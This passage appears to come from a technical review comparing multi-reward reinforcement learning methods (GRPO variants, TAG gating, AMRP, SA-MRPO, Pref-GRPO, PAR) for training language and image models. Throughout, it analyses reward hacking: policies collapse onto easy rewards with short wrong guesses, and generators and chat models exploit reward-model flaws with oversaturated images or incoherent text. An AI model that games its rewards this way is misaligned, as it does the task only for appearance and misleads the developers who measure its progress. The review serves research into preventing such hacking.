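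| Training reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: average tokens | Negative answers: pass@4 | Share of negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100.0% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 100.0% |
| Constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 91.9% |
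| Gated | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

MO-GRPO did no better than the plain sum of the rewards. Both rewards already ranged from 0 to 1, so it had no difference in range to correct, and equalizing their spreads didn't stop the model from guessing.

The 0.9 and 0.1 weights prevented the excess of negative answers on this model but not on a smaller one with 1.7 billion parameters, where pass@4 fell to 0.040. The researchers also tried weights between 0.1 and 0.5 for the easy reward on the smaller model. Every run still ended with almost only negative answers, though lower weights delayed this.

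The constraint's failure is weaker evidence against constraints than it seems, because the constraint applied to the easy reward. It required at least half of the responses to earn that reward and adjusted the reward's weight until they did. Once the model met the target, the weight fell to zero within about 20 steps and training continued on correctness alone, but by then the model had largely stopped solving problems. Li and colleagues didn't test a constraint that kept correctness above a minimum, which would better show whether constraints can protect a hard reward.

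A KL penalty didn't solve the problem either. The four-billion-parameter model still collapsed with a coefficient of 0.01, and it hardly learned anything with a coefficient of 1, where its single-attempt accuracy rose from 4.9% to only 5.1–5.4%.

The same thing happened in programming, where the easy reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. For the smaller Qwen model, pass@4 was 0.325 after training on correctness alone, 0.096 with the plain sum and 0.148 with MO-GRPO.

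Not every run collapsed, though, and collapse could come late. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on the plain sum of the correctness and negative-answer rewards matched the correctness-only run for most of training, but its accuracy then fell to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone. With a brevity reward, its accuracy fluctuated and ended at 0.579. In Llama models with a 128-token threshold, some ungated runs kept accuracies of 0.55 to 0.62 by fitting their reasoning into the limit, although MO-GRPO collapsed on both Llama models.

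These rewards were deliberately made tempting. The Qwen model averaged 310 tokens when trained on correctness alone, so a 200-token limit requires a large cut, and few developers would knowingly reward negative numbers. The experiments show that equal scales don't prevent collapse when one reward is this easy, but they provide less evidence about how often ordinary rewards cause it.

### Paying for the easy reward only after the hard one

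The gated method that Li and colleagues propose, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), uses the following reward for two yes-or-no scores:

R = hard × (1 + λ × easy) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 whether it is short or long, a long correct answer gets 0.5, and a short correct answer gets 1. A short wrong guess has the lowest reward, so it can never get a positive advantage. If every response in a group is wrong, all the rewards are zero and there is no update. With this reward, training in the simple model ends with the hard action for any ρ above zero.

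When brevity was the easy reward, the gated four-billion-parameter model reached a pass@4 of 0.581, and its responses were 44% shorter than those of the model trained on correctness alone. In the programming test, the gated 1.7-billion-parameter model solved slightly more problems than its correctness-only counterpart (0.355 against 0.325), and its programs ran faster on average.

Even with gating, the easy reward can lower accuracy. When λ = 1, a short style of answer that is right 30% of the time earns 0.30 on average, while a long style that is right 50% of the time earns 0.25. In general, the short style has the higher expected reward if its success rate is more than 1/(1 + λ) times that of the long one. Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover these unequal success rates because both actions in their model earn the two rewards together equally often. On the two Llama models, gating cut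 accuracy from 0.766 to 0.657 and 0.627. But the loss didn't depend much on λ in the one setting where the researchers varied it. Accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 for values from 0.25 to 4, compared with 0.310 for correctness alone.

A gate also doesn't guarantee that correct answers become more likely. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that a correct response can get a negative advantage when other rewards contribute to the total. This can still happen with TAG. If a group has seven short correct responses and one long correct response, the long one gets an advantage of −2.65.

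*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports that penalizing the length of wrong answers was the main cause of training collapse in its experiments. Applying the length signal only to correct answers removed that cause, but some runs still became unstable because the correct answers got too short. The paper's remedy adjusts the length budget during training and applies pressure to shorten answers only when accuracy is high enough. On a standard mathematics test, this cut the number of tokens by 62% and kept accuracy close to the original model's.

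Gating can make answers longer or shorter, depending on the ungated reward's effect. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it made them longer because the model trained without gating had already brought nearly every response under the limit. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), rewarding brevity only in correct answers led to higher accuracy and shorter responses than rewarding it in all answers. The paper attributes this to the ungated reward scoring short wrong answers and long correct ones about equally, which weakens the pressure to shorten the correct ones.

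If the main reward is a graded score, the gate can be graded too. The search agent in *What Broke & Why* earned an F1 score from 0 to 1 for how well its answer matched the reference. Its secondary rewards were multiplied by F1 × sigmoid(F1), which is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Such a gate risks also reducing the penalties on wrong answers. A completely wrong answer always scores 0, so a perfect answer scores higher only if its secondary rewards add up to more than −1.37.

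Developers usually know which reward should control the gate. When they don't, Li and colleagues train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and choose the reward that moves the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that an easily exploited reward pushes the model into behaviour it almost never showed before. This method picked correctness in every setting they tested. On the four-billion-parameter model, training on brevity alone moved the policy 4.2 times as far as training on correctness. They acknowledge, however, that the reward that moves the policy least isn't necessarily the one designers care about.

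A model can't learn anything from a gated reward on problems it never solves. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, avoid this by using a separate specialist model for each main skill. They rank the objectives by priority, check each response against them, and train the main model to imitate the specialist for the first objective the response fails. A wrong answer therefore always leads to training on correctness, even if every answer in the group is wrong. With four specialists, the main model kept about 90% of the accuracy gain from specialization, while the next best method kept about 57%. The comparison included gated rewards and GDPO with correctness weighted 25 to 1. However, developers have to train the specialists first, and with two specialists the main model picked up only 46.9% of the gain in conciseness.

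### Weights that change during training

Another approach keeps the easy reward but lowers its weight once the model has learned it. Yuan and colleagues developed Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP) after seeing the collapse described in the opening section, in which their model settled on short, well-formatted wrong answers. The rewards for accuracy, format and length all ran from 0 to 1. The length reward was 1 for responses up to 2,800 tokens and dropped to 0 at 3,000, so it didn't require short answers. The format reward required reasoning and an answer inside the right tags, which a short response can complete without running out of space.

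AMRP keeps a running mean μ, a standard deviation σ and the latest change in the mean, Δ, for each reward. It combines them into a priority:

priority = softplus(kₛ(μ̄ − μ)) × (1 + λσ/μ) × softplus(−kₚΔ)

Here μ̄ is the average of the rewards' means, and kₛ, λ and kₚ are settings. Softplus is a smooth function close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. The priority is therefore high for a reward that lags behind the others, varies a lot relative to its mean, or has stopped improving. AMRP scales the priorities so that the weights average 1.

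Suppose all three rewards are yes-or-no scores, with a mean of 0.2 for accuracy and 0.9 for both format and length, and none of them is changing. The standard deviations are then 0.4 for accuracy and 0.3 for the other two. With kₛ = 5 and λ = 1, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.73, while format and length get about 0.14 each. Accuracy counts about 20 times as much as format or length, even though all three have the same range and similar spreads.

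The table shows results for the four-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over three mathematics test sets. The last column is the average of the other three.

| Training method | Accuracy | Format | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| GRPO, fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| GDPO, fixed equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 74.9 |
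| GRPO with AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| GDPO with AMRP | 57.2 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 63.1 |

Normalizing each reward separately recovered 15 of the 18 points of accuracy that GRPO had lost, but the model was still less accurate than before training. This is good evidence that separate normalization can help, although GDPO's extra batch step may account for part of the gain. AMRP raised accuracy above the starting level, but its format and length scores were lower than with fixed weights, which explains its lower combined average. Yuan and colleagues attribute these lower scores to difficult problems, where the model reasons for longer and may reach the 3,000-token limit before closing its tags.

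The trade-off was smaller or absent in other experiments. For a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, AMRP raised accuracy from 15.9 to 18.6 with little change in the other scores. For a Llama model trained to answer questions with citations, AMRP raised both correctness (from 37.4 to 65.7) and citation quality (from 81.0 to 85.4).

When Yuan and colleagues gave accuracy twice the weight of format and length throughout training, the Qwen model's accuracy was 45.9, compared with 57.4 when they used the same two-to-one preference only as a starting point for AMRP's weights.

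The main results come from single runs. The default settings were also the best of 12 combinations the researchers tried on the same mathematics tests. The others gave accuracies between 54.5 and 59.1. All of these were well above the accuracy with fixed weights under GRPO, but two were slightly below the untrained model's accuracy.

AMRP may also have been tested on an easier problem than TAG. The Qwen model started at 55.9% accuracy in Yuan and colleagues' tests, but solved only 4.9% of problems on a single attempt in Li and colleagues' experiments. If every answer in a group is wrong, lowering the weights on format and length together has no effect under GRPO, because its normalization cancels the change. AMRP can shift training towards accuracy only in groups with both correct and wrong answers.

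AMRP also depends on the absolute level of the scores, because it treats a low average as a sign that the policy has more to learn. A reward that can never exceed 0.3 would appear to lag behind the others and would keep a large weight even after the policy had reached that maximum.

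## What happens when rewards are measured against a floor or a ceiling?

Min-max scaling can take its floor and ceiling from the lowest and highest scores in the group or from limits that developers fix in advance. The choice matters most when the model has nearly mastered one of the rewards. In this example, four responses differ widely in accuracy but hardly at all in format:

| Response | Accuracy | Format | Total, observed limits | Total, fixed limits of 0 and 1 |
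|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.97 | 1.00 + 0.00 = 1.00 | 1.57 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 + 1.00 = 1.75 | 1.50 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.00 + 0.33 = 0.33 | 1.18 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.00 + 0.67 = 0.67 | 1.19 |

With observed limits, a lead of 0.03 in format counts as much as a lead of 0.40 in accuracy, so B wins. A wins with fixed limits because a point of format then always counts as much as a point of accuracy. The optimization pressure on format is 0.55 with observed limits and −0.13 with fixed ones.

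Fixed limits let a graded reward lose influence as its scores bunch near the ceiling. They make no difference to a yes-or-no reward, because the lowest and highest observed scores are already 0 and 1 in any group where the scores differ. If 19 of 20 responses have the right format, the one failure scores a full point lower with either fixed or observed limits. Fixed limits also don't help when all the accuracy scores are equal, because GRPO's division then magnifies the tiny spread in format scores.

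No published training study seems to have compared observed and fixed limits while keeping everything else the same. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on writing tasks, with a judge model scoring each response on about 30 criteria. One version averaged the raw scores. Another first passed them through a sigmoid, a fixed function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. The third clipped the scores to an interval estimated from each group, from the median of its low scores to the median of its high ones. On a writing benchmark, the untrained model scored 43.3, compared with 45.8 after training on raw scores, 48.5 with the sigmoid and 52.2 with clipping.

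Limits estimated from the group worked better than fixed ones here, but this is weak evidence about min-max scaling. The clipping used one interval for all the criteria, so it cut off extreme scores without spreading out scores on criteria where they barely differed.

Stretching can also make the total score less accurate. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to rescale each criterion so that failing responses averaged 0 and passing responses averaged 1. The share of groups that the total score ranked perfectly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Part of the reason is that rescaling gives more weight to the judge's errors on criteria where the gap between the two averages was small. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, dividing by a gap of 20 points reduces it to 0.05, but dividing by a gap of 2 points reduces it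 only to 0.5.

Fixed limits are hard to choose for a learned reward because it usually has no natural floor or ceiling. *FLOORA* (2026) describes a language model for architectural design, trained on an unbounded preference score and several checks scored from 0 to 1. Without normalization, the preference score climbed to an average of 28.7. Geometric correctness ended at 0.38 and compliance with functional requirements at 0.76, both much lower than with normalization.

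### Giving less weight to rewards near their ceiling

Converting each reward to z-scores removes the benefit of fixed limits, even for a reward whose scores run only from 0.97 to 1.00. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* keeps the z-scores but adds a weight that shrinks as a reward approaches its ceiling. The method, SA-MRPO, has five steps:

1. Fix a floor and a ceiling for each reward. In all the paper's experiments, these are 0 and 1.
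2. Convert each reward to z-scores within the group, as GDPO does.
3. Average each reward over the whole batch and calculate its saturation ratio, s = (batch average − floor) / (ceiling − floor).
4. Multiply each reward's z-scores by its ordinary weight and by (1 − s)^γ, then add the results.
5. Normalize the sums across the batch.

The exponent γ (gamma) sets how strongly saturation reduces the weight. At γ = 0, it has no effect and the method is the same as GDPO. Suppose the format reward averages 0.95 and correctness averages 0.20, so that 0.05 and 0.80 of their ranges remain:

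| γ | Weight on format | Weight on correctness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 1 to 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 1 to 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 1 to 8 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1 to 16 |

Only the ratio between the two weights matters, because the last step rescales the sums. If both rewards averaged 0.95, both weights would be small, but the updates would be as large as GDPO's and would balance the rewards in the same way.

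The weights can turn a response's advantage from positive to negative. Take a well-formatted wrong answer with a z-score of +1.2 for format and −0.6 for correctness. With equal weights, its total is +0.6. At γ = 0.75, the total is 0.11 × 1.2 − 0.85 × 0.6 = −0.38. The paper proves that the sign changes exactly once, at

γ* = ln(a/c) / ln(b₂/b₁)

Here a is the size of the positive contribution from the more saturated reward, and c is the size of the negative contribution from the less saturated one, both before saturation weighting. The remaining shares of the two rewards' ranges are b₁ and b₂. The formula requires a > c. In the example, γ* = ln 2 / ln 16 = 0.25, so any larger exponent makes the advantage negative.

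The same formula, with the signs reversed, shows when SA-MRPO solves the problem of rare failures. In the earlier group of 20, half the responses were correct, and the only badly formatted response was one of these. Per-reward normalization gave it 1.00 − 4.36 = −3.36. If the whole batch has the same averages as this group, that response's total becomes positive when γ rises above 0.64. With γ = 1, it gets 0.5 × 1.00 − 0.05 × 4.36 = +0.28 before the final step, while the wrong, well-formatted responses get −0.49.

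Smaller exponents don't fully offset the effect of the z-scores. At a pass rate of p, multiplying a failure's z-score by (1 − p)^γ gives −√p × (1 − p)^(γ − ½). When γ is below 0.5, the penalty for a failure still grows as failures become rarer. At 0.5 it levels off near 1, and above 0.5 it shrinks towards zero.

### Higher accuracy and longer answers

The paper's most careful comparison used a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with rewards for correctness and length. The length reward was 1 for responses up to 1,024 tokens and fell to 0 at 2,048. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and average response length, based on two or three training runs per method.

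| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

SA-MRPO was 7.3 points more accurate than GDPO, but its responses were 76% longer. It used 61% fewer tokens than the untrained model and was about as accurate. Its 2.1-point lead in accuracy over that model was no larger than the standard deviation between its runs.

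SAW weights each reward by its standard deviation relative to its average, which also reduces the weight of a high-scoring reward that varies little. Its responses were as long as SA-MRPO's, and its accuracy was only 2.5 points lower, a gap too small to be sure of with two or three runs. Much of the improvement over GDPO may therefore come from weakening the length reward, regardless of the rule used to weaken it. A GDPO run with a lower fixed weight on length would have tested this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

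The paper also measured both rewards on problems from the training collection. The last column applies the weight formula to those final averages.

| Method | Correctness reward | Length reward | Weight on correctness relative to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 | 1.0 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.986 | 2.5 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.966 | 3.9 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 | 3.9 |
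| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | 0.540 | 0.899 | 4.6 |

Raising the exponent γ from 0.5 to 1 hardly changes the final ratio of the weights, because the length reward regains weight when longer responses push it further below its ceiling. This keeps the policy optimizing the easy length reward, but it also limits how far a developer can favour correctness by raising γ.

The other comparisons with GDPO used one training run per setting. In mathematics, SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 of 15 comparisons and more often exceeded the length limit in 10 of them, though never in more than 1.7% of responses. The largest gain in accuracy was on AIME 2024, from 11.5% to 16.5%. In programming, one reward was for the share of tests passed and the other for running without errors. SA-MRPO's programs passed more tests on three of four benchmarks, by 0.6 to 2.3 points, but crashed more often on two of those three. On the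 fourth, they did worse on both measures.

The best exponent, γ, also varied. For a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy over five benchmarks peaked at 28.0% with γ = 0.5, compared with 26.4% at γ = 0.

### Ceilings that the policy cannot reach

SA-MRPO treats the distance to the ceiling as room for improvement, which is wrong if the policy can't reach the ceiling. Suppose a strict judge scores writing from 0 to 1 but never gives more than 0.60, and the policy already averages 0.60. If correctness averages 0.90, the weights at γ = 1 are 0.40 for writing and 0.10 for correctness. Writing gets four times the weight of correctness even though its score can't rise, and any remaining differences in the writing scores may be mostly noise. Lowering the writing ceiling to 0.60 would reduce that weight to zero, but the developers would first have to find out that 0.60 is the real maximum.

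*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* acknowledges this problem and tests one version of it in an appendix. The researchers trained the three-billion-parameter model with a length reward that was wrongly set to zero for 10% or 30% of responses. At 30%, the average length reward can't rise much above 0.70, so its weight at γ = 0.75 can't fall much below 0.41. Without the errors, the weight would fall to 0.11 when the average reached 0.95.

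With 10% of the rewards corrupted, no method's correctness changed by more than 0.4 points. With 30% corrupted, correctness was lower than with clean training by 10.2 points for DVAO, 5.9 for GDPO, 2.3 for SAW and 2.1 for SA-MRPO at γ = 0.75. Clean training had raised correctness by 9.9 to 11.7 points, so DVAO lost nearly all its gain, probably because the false zeros increase the variance of the length reward, which increases its weight under DVAO.

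SA-MRPO performed well in these single runs, but the test conditions favoured it. Correctness averaged only about a third of its maximum, so even after the corruption the length reward probably remained closer to its ceiling and received the smaller weight. If the corrupted reward had averaged less than correctness, SA-MRPO would have given it the larger weight.

An easy reward may have a low average because the policy hasn't started to learn it. Yuan and colleagues tested a rule that gives more weight to lower-scoring rewards. Combined with GDPO, the rule reached an accuracy of 43.0 in mathematics, compared with 52.5 for fixed equal weights, while the format and length scores both rose to 99.6. The untrained model had scored much lower for format than for accuracy, so the rule probably began by pushing it towards the format reward. With GRPO, the same rule raised accuracy from 37.5 to 43.5.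 Removing the shortfall signal from AMRP, their own method, lowered accuracy from 60.7 to 57.0. Shortfall can therefore be useful for setting weights, but it is unreliable on its own.

*PersonalPlan* (2026), which trains a model to plan programming lessons, reduces the risk by keeping every weight between 0.05 and 0.70. It compares each of three rewards with a target of 0.40 instead of the maximum score. A reward that can't reach the target still gains weight, but only up to 0.70.

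For some tasks, nobody knows the highest attainable score. In *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs that choose the most valuable combination of items under a set of constraints. They had no proven optimum, so they compared the programs with the best solution that any tested method had found. The largest part of the training reward was the normalized value of each program's solution, and they report that the results were sensitive to how they normalized it.

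### A separate ceiling for each prompt

A ceiling that suits the average prompt may still be wrong for many individual prompts. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about image generators. It scored 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest scores differed between prompts. If good images for one prompt reach at most 0.7 and those for another reach 0.9, the generator can reach a common target of 0.9 on the first prompt only by exploiting flaws in the reward model.

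The formal version of the argument is less convincing. It uses a loss of the form C − Σ wₖRₖ, which is a common target C minus the weighted sum of the rewards. But C is a constant, so changing it doesn't affect the gradient or the training, and nothing in the loss stops training from pushing scores higher once the generator's images for a prompt are as good as they can be. The proof also assumes much of its conclusion, because it treats images that score above the maximum for acceptable images as unacceptable to people.

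GRPO has no such common target because it compares each response with others to the same prompt. SA-MRPO partly restores one by measuring saturation as an average over the whole batch, which includes both prompts the model has mastered and prompts it can't solve.

Ba and colleagues replace the common target with a separate set of targets for each prompt. Their method, PG-OT, generates 50 images per prompt and scores each with four reward models. It then keeps the *Pareto frontier*, the images that no other image beats on one reward without scoring lower on another. During training, the loss is the distance between the scores of new images and the scores of the frontier images.

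PG-OT uses optimal transport to decide which frontier point each new image should move towards. Optimal transport matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible, and here the distance is the squared distance between their scores. Suppose there are two rewards, the frontier has points at (0.9, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.9), and two new images score (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Matching each image with the frontier point that has a similar balance of rewards gives a squared distance of 0.13 per image, while the opposite matching gives 0.25. PG-OT therefore pulls the first image mainly towards a high score on the first reward and the second image mainly towards a high score on the second. A weighted sum would trade one reward against the other at the same rate for both images.

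PG-OT also drops reward models that the generator starts to exploit. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o inspects sample images for the visual defects typical of each reward model. In the main run, it found oversaturated colours and vertical stripes at step 200, so PG-OT removed the reward model responsible and returned to the checkpoint from step 100. It removed another at step 600. The two remaining models predicted human preferences with about 88% accuracy, compared with 60% and 73% for the two removed. After step 800, PG-OT took its targets from the best new images instead of the original frontier, so the ceiling could rise as the generator improved.

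Average scores can hide reward hacking, because a large gain on one reward can make up for losses on the others. Ba and colleagues therefore introduced two measures that compare each image with one from the original generator:

- The *joint domination rate* (JDR) is the share of images that score at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one.
- The *joint collapse rate* (JCR) is the share for which the original image is better in the same sense.

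If the rewards were independent and each was as likely to rise as to fall, the JDR would be 25% for two rewards and about 6% for four. The table shows the JDR for the two strong rewards that PG-OT kept, then both rates for all four.

| Method | JDR, two rewards | JDR, four rewards | JCR, four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single reward | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Weighted sum, 2:3:2:3 | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
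| PG-OT frontiers only | 34.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Frontiers, weak rewards removed | 38.5% | 14.9% | 4.3% |
| Full PG-OT | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

Human judges preferred the full method's images 76% of the time over the original generator's, 80% over the weighted sum's, and 61% over those from the best single reward.

These results support the method as a whole more than they support the argument about ceilings. With prompt-specific frontiers alone, fewer images improved on all four rewards than with the weighted sum, and more got worse on all four. The four-reward JDR doubled when the system also removed the weak reward models. The 48.0% figure covers only the two rewards that PG-OT trained on to the end, while the weighted sum included all four. A weighted sum of just those two would have been a fairer comparison.

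PG-OT was designed for images, and Li and colleagues later found that a version adapted to language models still collapsed onto the easy reward. Ceilings estimated from samples are also unreliable for hard problems. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, it has a 36% chance of failing 50 times in a row. The estimated ceiling for correctness would then be zero, and the model would appear to have nothing more to learn from the problem.

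## Do ranks and bounded scores limit exploitation?

Ranking the responses in a group discards the gaps between their scores. Suppose a flawed reward model scores seven ordinary responses between 5 and 6, and gives 40 to an eighth that repeats a phrase the model overrates. The eighth response ranks one place above the runner-up, just as it would if it had scored 6.1. If GRPO then normalizes the ranks, the eighth response gets an advantage of +1.53, compared with +2.65 if GRPO normalizes the raw scores. Ranking therefore reduces the advantage of the exploit by about 42%.

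However, the exploit still ranks first, so training still makes it more likely. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies reward hacking in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. That choice depends only on the order of the scores, yet hacking still happens, so ranks help only to the extent that the order is right.

Ranks also turn a negligible lead into a full place. Suppose two responses differ in true quality by 0.02, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The better response then gets the higher score only 56% of the time, but whichever response scores higher gains a full place. Ranks therefore magnify noise in groups of near-ties, as z-scores do.

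Choi and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on chat prompts with rank-based advantages. By step 175, it had matched the validation reward that GRPO reached only at the end of training, and its responses won 52% of comparisons with the final GRPO model's. This is evidence of faster training, but not of less exploitation, because a policy that exploits a reward also raises it quickly. Some of the speed may come from larger updates, since rank-based advantages are more spread out than z-scores.

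### Adding ranks is a Borda count

Adding ranks across several rewards is the same calculation as a Borda count, a voting method in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate earns one point for every candidate ranked below it. Here the rewards are the voters and the responses are the candidates. In the earlier example with five responses, B won the rank sum by coming second on both rewards.

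This helps ranks limit exploitation when only one of the rewards has a flaw. In a group of eight, an exploit that comes first on the flawed reward and last on a sound one earns 7 points and 0 points. Its total equals the group average, so its advantage is zero. With z-scores, it would get +2.65 from the flawed reward and, if the sound scores are evenly spaced, −1.53 from the other, for a total of +1.12.

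A reward model trained on human comparisons already resembles a Borda count, with people as the voters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines a response's Borda score as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The paper presents a theorem that the standard training method ranks responses by this score under two idealized conditions. Training must use the exact share of people who prefer each response in every pair, and the reward model must be able to give each response any score.

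The best-fitting scores make each response's average predicted chance of winning equal to its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

The resulting order can differ from a majority vote. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others with 60% support, so its Borda score is 0.6. Y gets 40% against X and 100% against Z, so its score is 0.7. The fitted reward model scores Y about 0.3 points above X, so it predicts that 58% of people prefer Y to X, when 60% prefer X. If developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority winner, the order follows the Copeland rule, which counts pairwise victories, and X comes first.

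Halpern and colleagues note that Borda scores favour broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, which critics say rewards blandness. Adding near-copies of a response can also change the scores, a problem discussed in the next section.

The theorem somewhat supports the view that the order of learned scores means more than the gaps between them. But it covers only responses that people might have compared. A policy usually finds exploits among responses unlike any in the training data, where the order may be as wrong as the scores.

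### Win rates instead of image scores

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied ranking to an image generator. Reward models often give nearly identical scores to images made from the same prompt, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the tiny gaps. The paper calls this an "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking to it. Training on the reward model HPSv2 produced badly oversaturated images from about step 160, and training on another, UnifiedReward, made images unnaturally dark, even though the scores kept rising in both cases.

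Pref-GRPO has a judge model compare every pair of images in the group and uses each image's win rate as its reward:

win rate = number of other images it beats / (group size − 1)

GRPO then normalizes the win rates like any other reward. The paper argues that win rates prevent the magnification because they spread out between 0 and 1. This can't be the whole explanation, since GRPO gives the advantages a standard deviation of 1 however spread out the rewards are. If the judge's choices are consistent, eight images always get the same eight advantages, from −1.53 to +1.53, however similar the images are. Win rates do limit outliers, though, and a judge that sees two images side by side may order them more reliably.

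One experiment separates the effect of ranking from that of the new judge. The researchers converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates, which keeps the same reward model but discards how much higher one image scores than another. In the table, UniGenBench and GenEval measure how well images match their prompts, while ImageReward and Aesthetic are learned quality scores that were not used in training.

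| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.30 | 62.92 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Ranking alone added 0.7 points on UniGenBench, and the pairwise judge added another 5.1, so most of the improvement in following prompts came from the judge. But Wang and colleagues consider ranking the main stabilizing factor, because the drift towards dark images largely disappeared when they converted the scores to ranks. This is good evidence that ranking can weaken a hack, but it comes from inspecting sample images. The problem did not show up in the quality scores, which were higher even for the HPSv2-trained model than for the untrained one.

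The method still worked when the judge made some errors. When the researchers reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92. Adding a second reward for matching the text raised the score slightly, to 70.02, with a small loss of image quality and no obvious hacking. The main drawback is the extra computation, because eight images need 28 comparisons instead of eight scores. Computing the rewards took seven seconds per step instead of three.

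Every comparison produces one winner and one loser, so the average win rate in a group is always 0.5. The training curve for this reward therefore stays flat whether the images are getting better or worse, and developers need a separate measure to detect progress or reward hacking.

In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyse how GRPO treats rewards that depend on the other responses in the group. They study the version that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Its expected update credits each response with its own reward, minus 1/(K − 1) times its effect on the others' rewards, where K is the group size. If the reward is a win rate, a win raises one response's reward and lowers the others' by the same total amount, so GRPO in effect counts the win K/(K − 1) times. That factor is 2 in a group of two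 and 1.14 in a group of eight.

If the win rate is the only reward, the factor only makes the updates larger, and Gao and colleagues describe Pref-GRPO as "harmless alone". When a developer adds an ordinary reward, the win rate counts for more than its stated weight (14% more in a group of eight). They also show that the update no longer optimizes any fixed objective. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy could keep cycling among them.

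### Flattening the largest leads

Bounded rewards keep some information about the size of small leads but flatten large ones. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose that a reward should have an upper limit and should rise quickly at first, then level off. They argue that very large rewards destabilize PPO's critic, the network that estimates how much reward to expect, and that hacking is more common at high scores.

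Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares a response's score r with the score r_ref of a response that the model wrote before reinforcement learning. It passes the difference through a sigmoid:

shaped reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

| Lead over the reference | Shaped reward | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.011 |
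| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00003 |

For a reward model trained on comparisons, the shaped reward is the predicted probability that people prefer the new response to the reference. By default, PAR averages this probability over ten references, although a single reference worked about as well.

In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO on about 33,000 examples. The win rates below are length-adjusted results from AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 judging each trained model against the model before reinforcement learning. MT-Bench scores answers from 0 to 10.

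| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Z-score, running statistics | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one SD around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Min-max, running limits | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score produced long or incoherent answers that the reward model rated highly. For example, the trained model answered a request for slides about chips in aerospace with a string of loosely related technical words.

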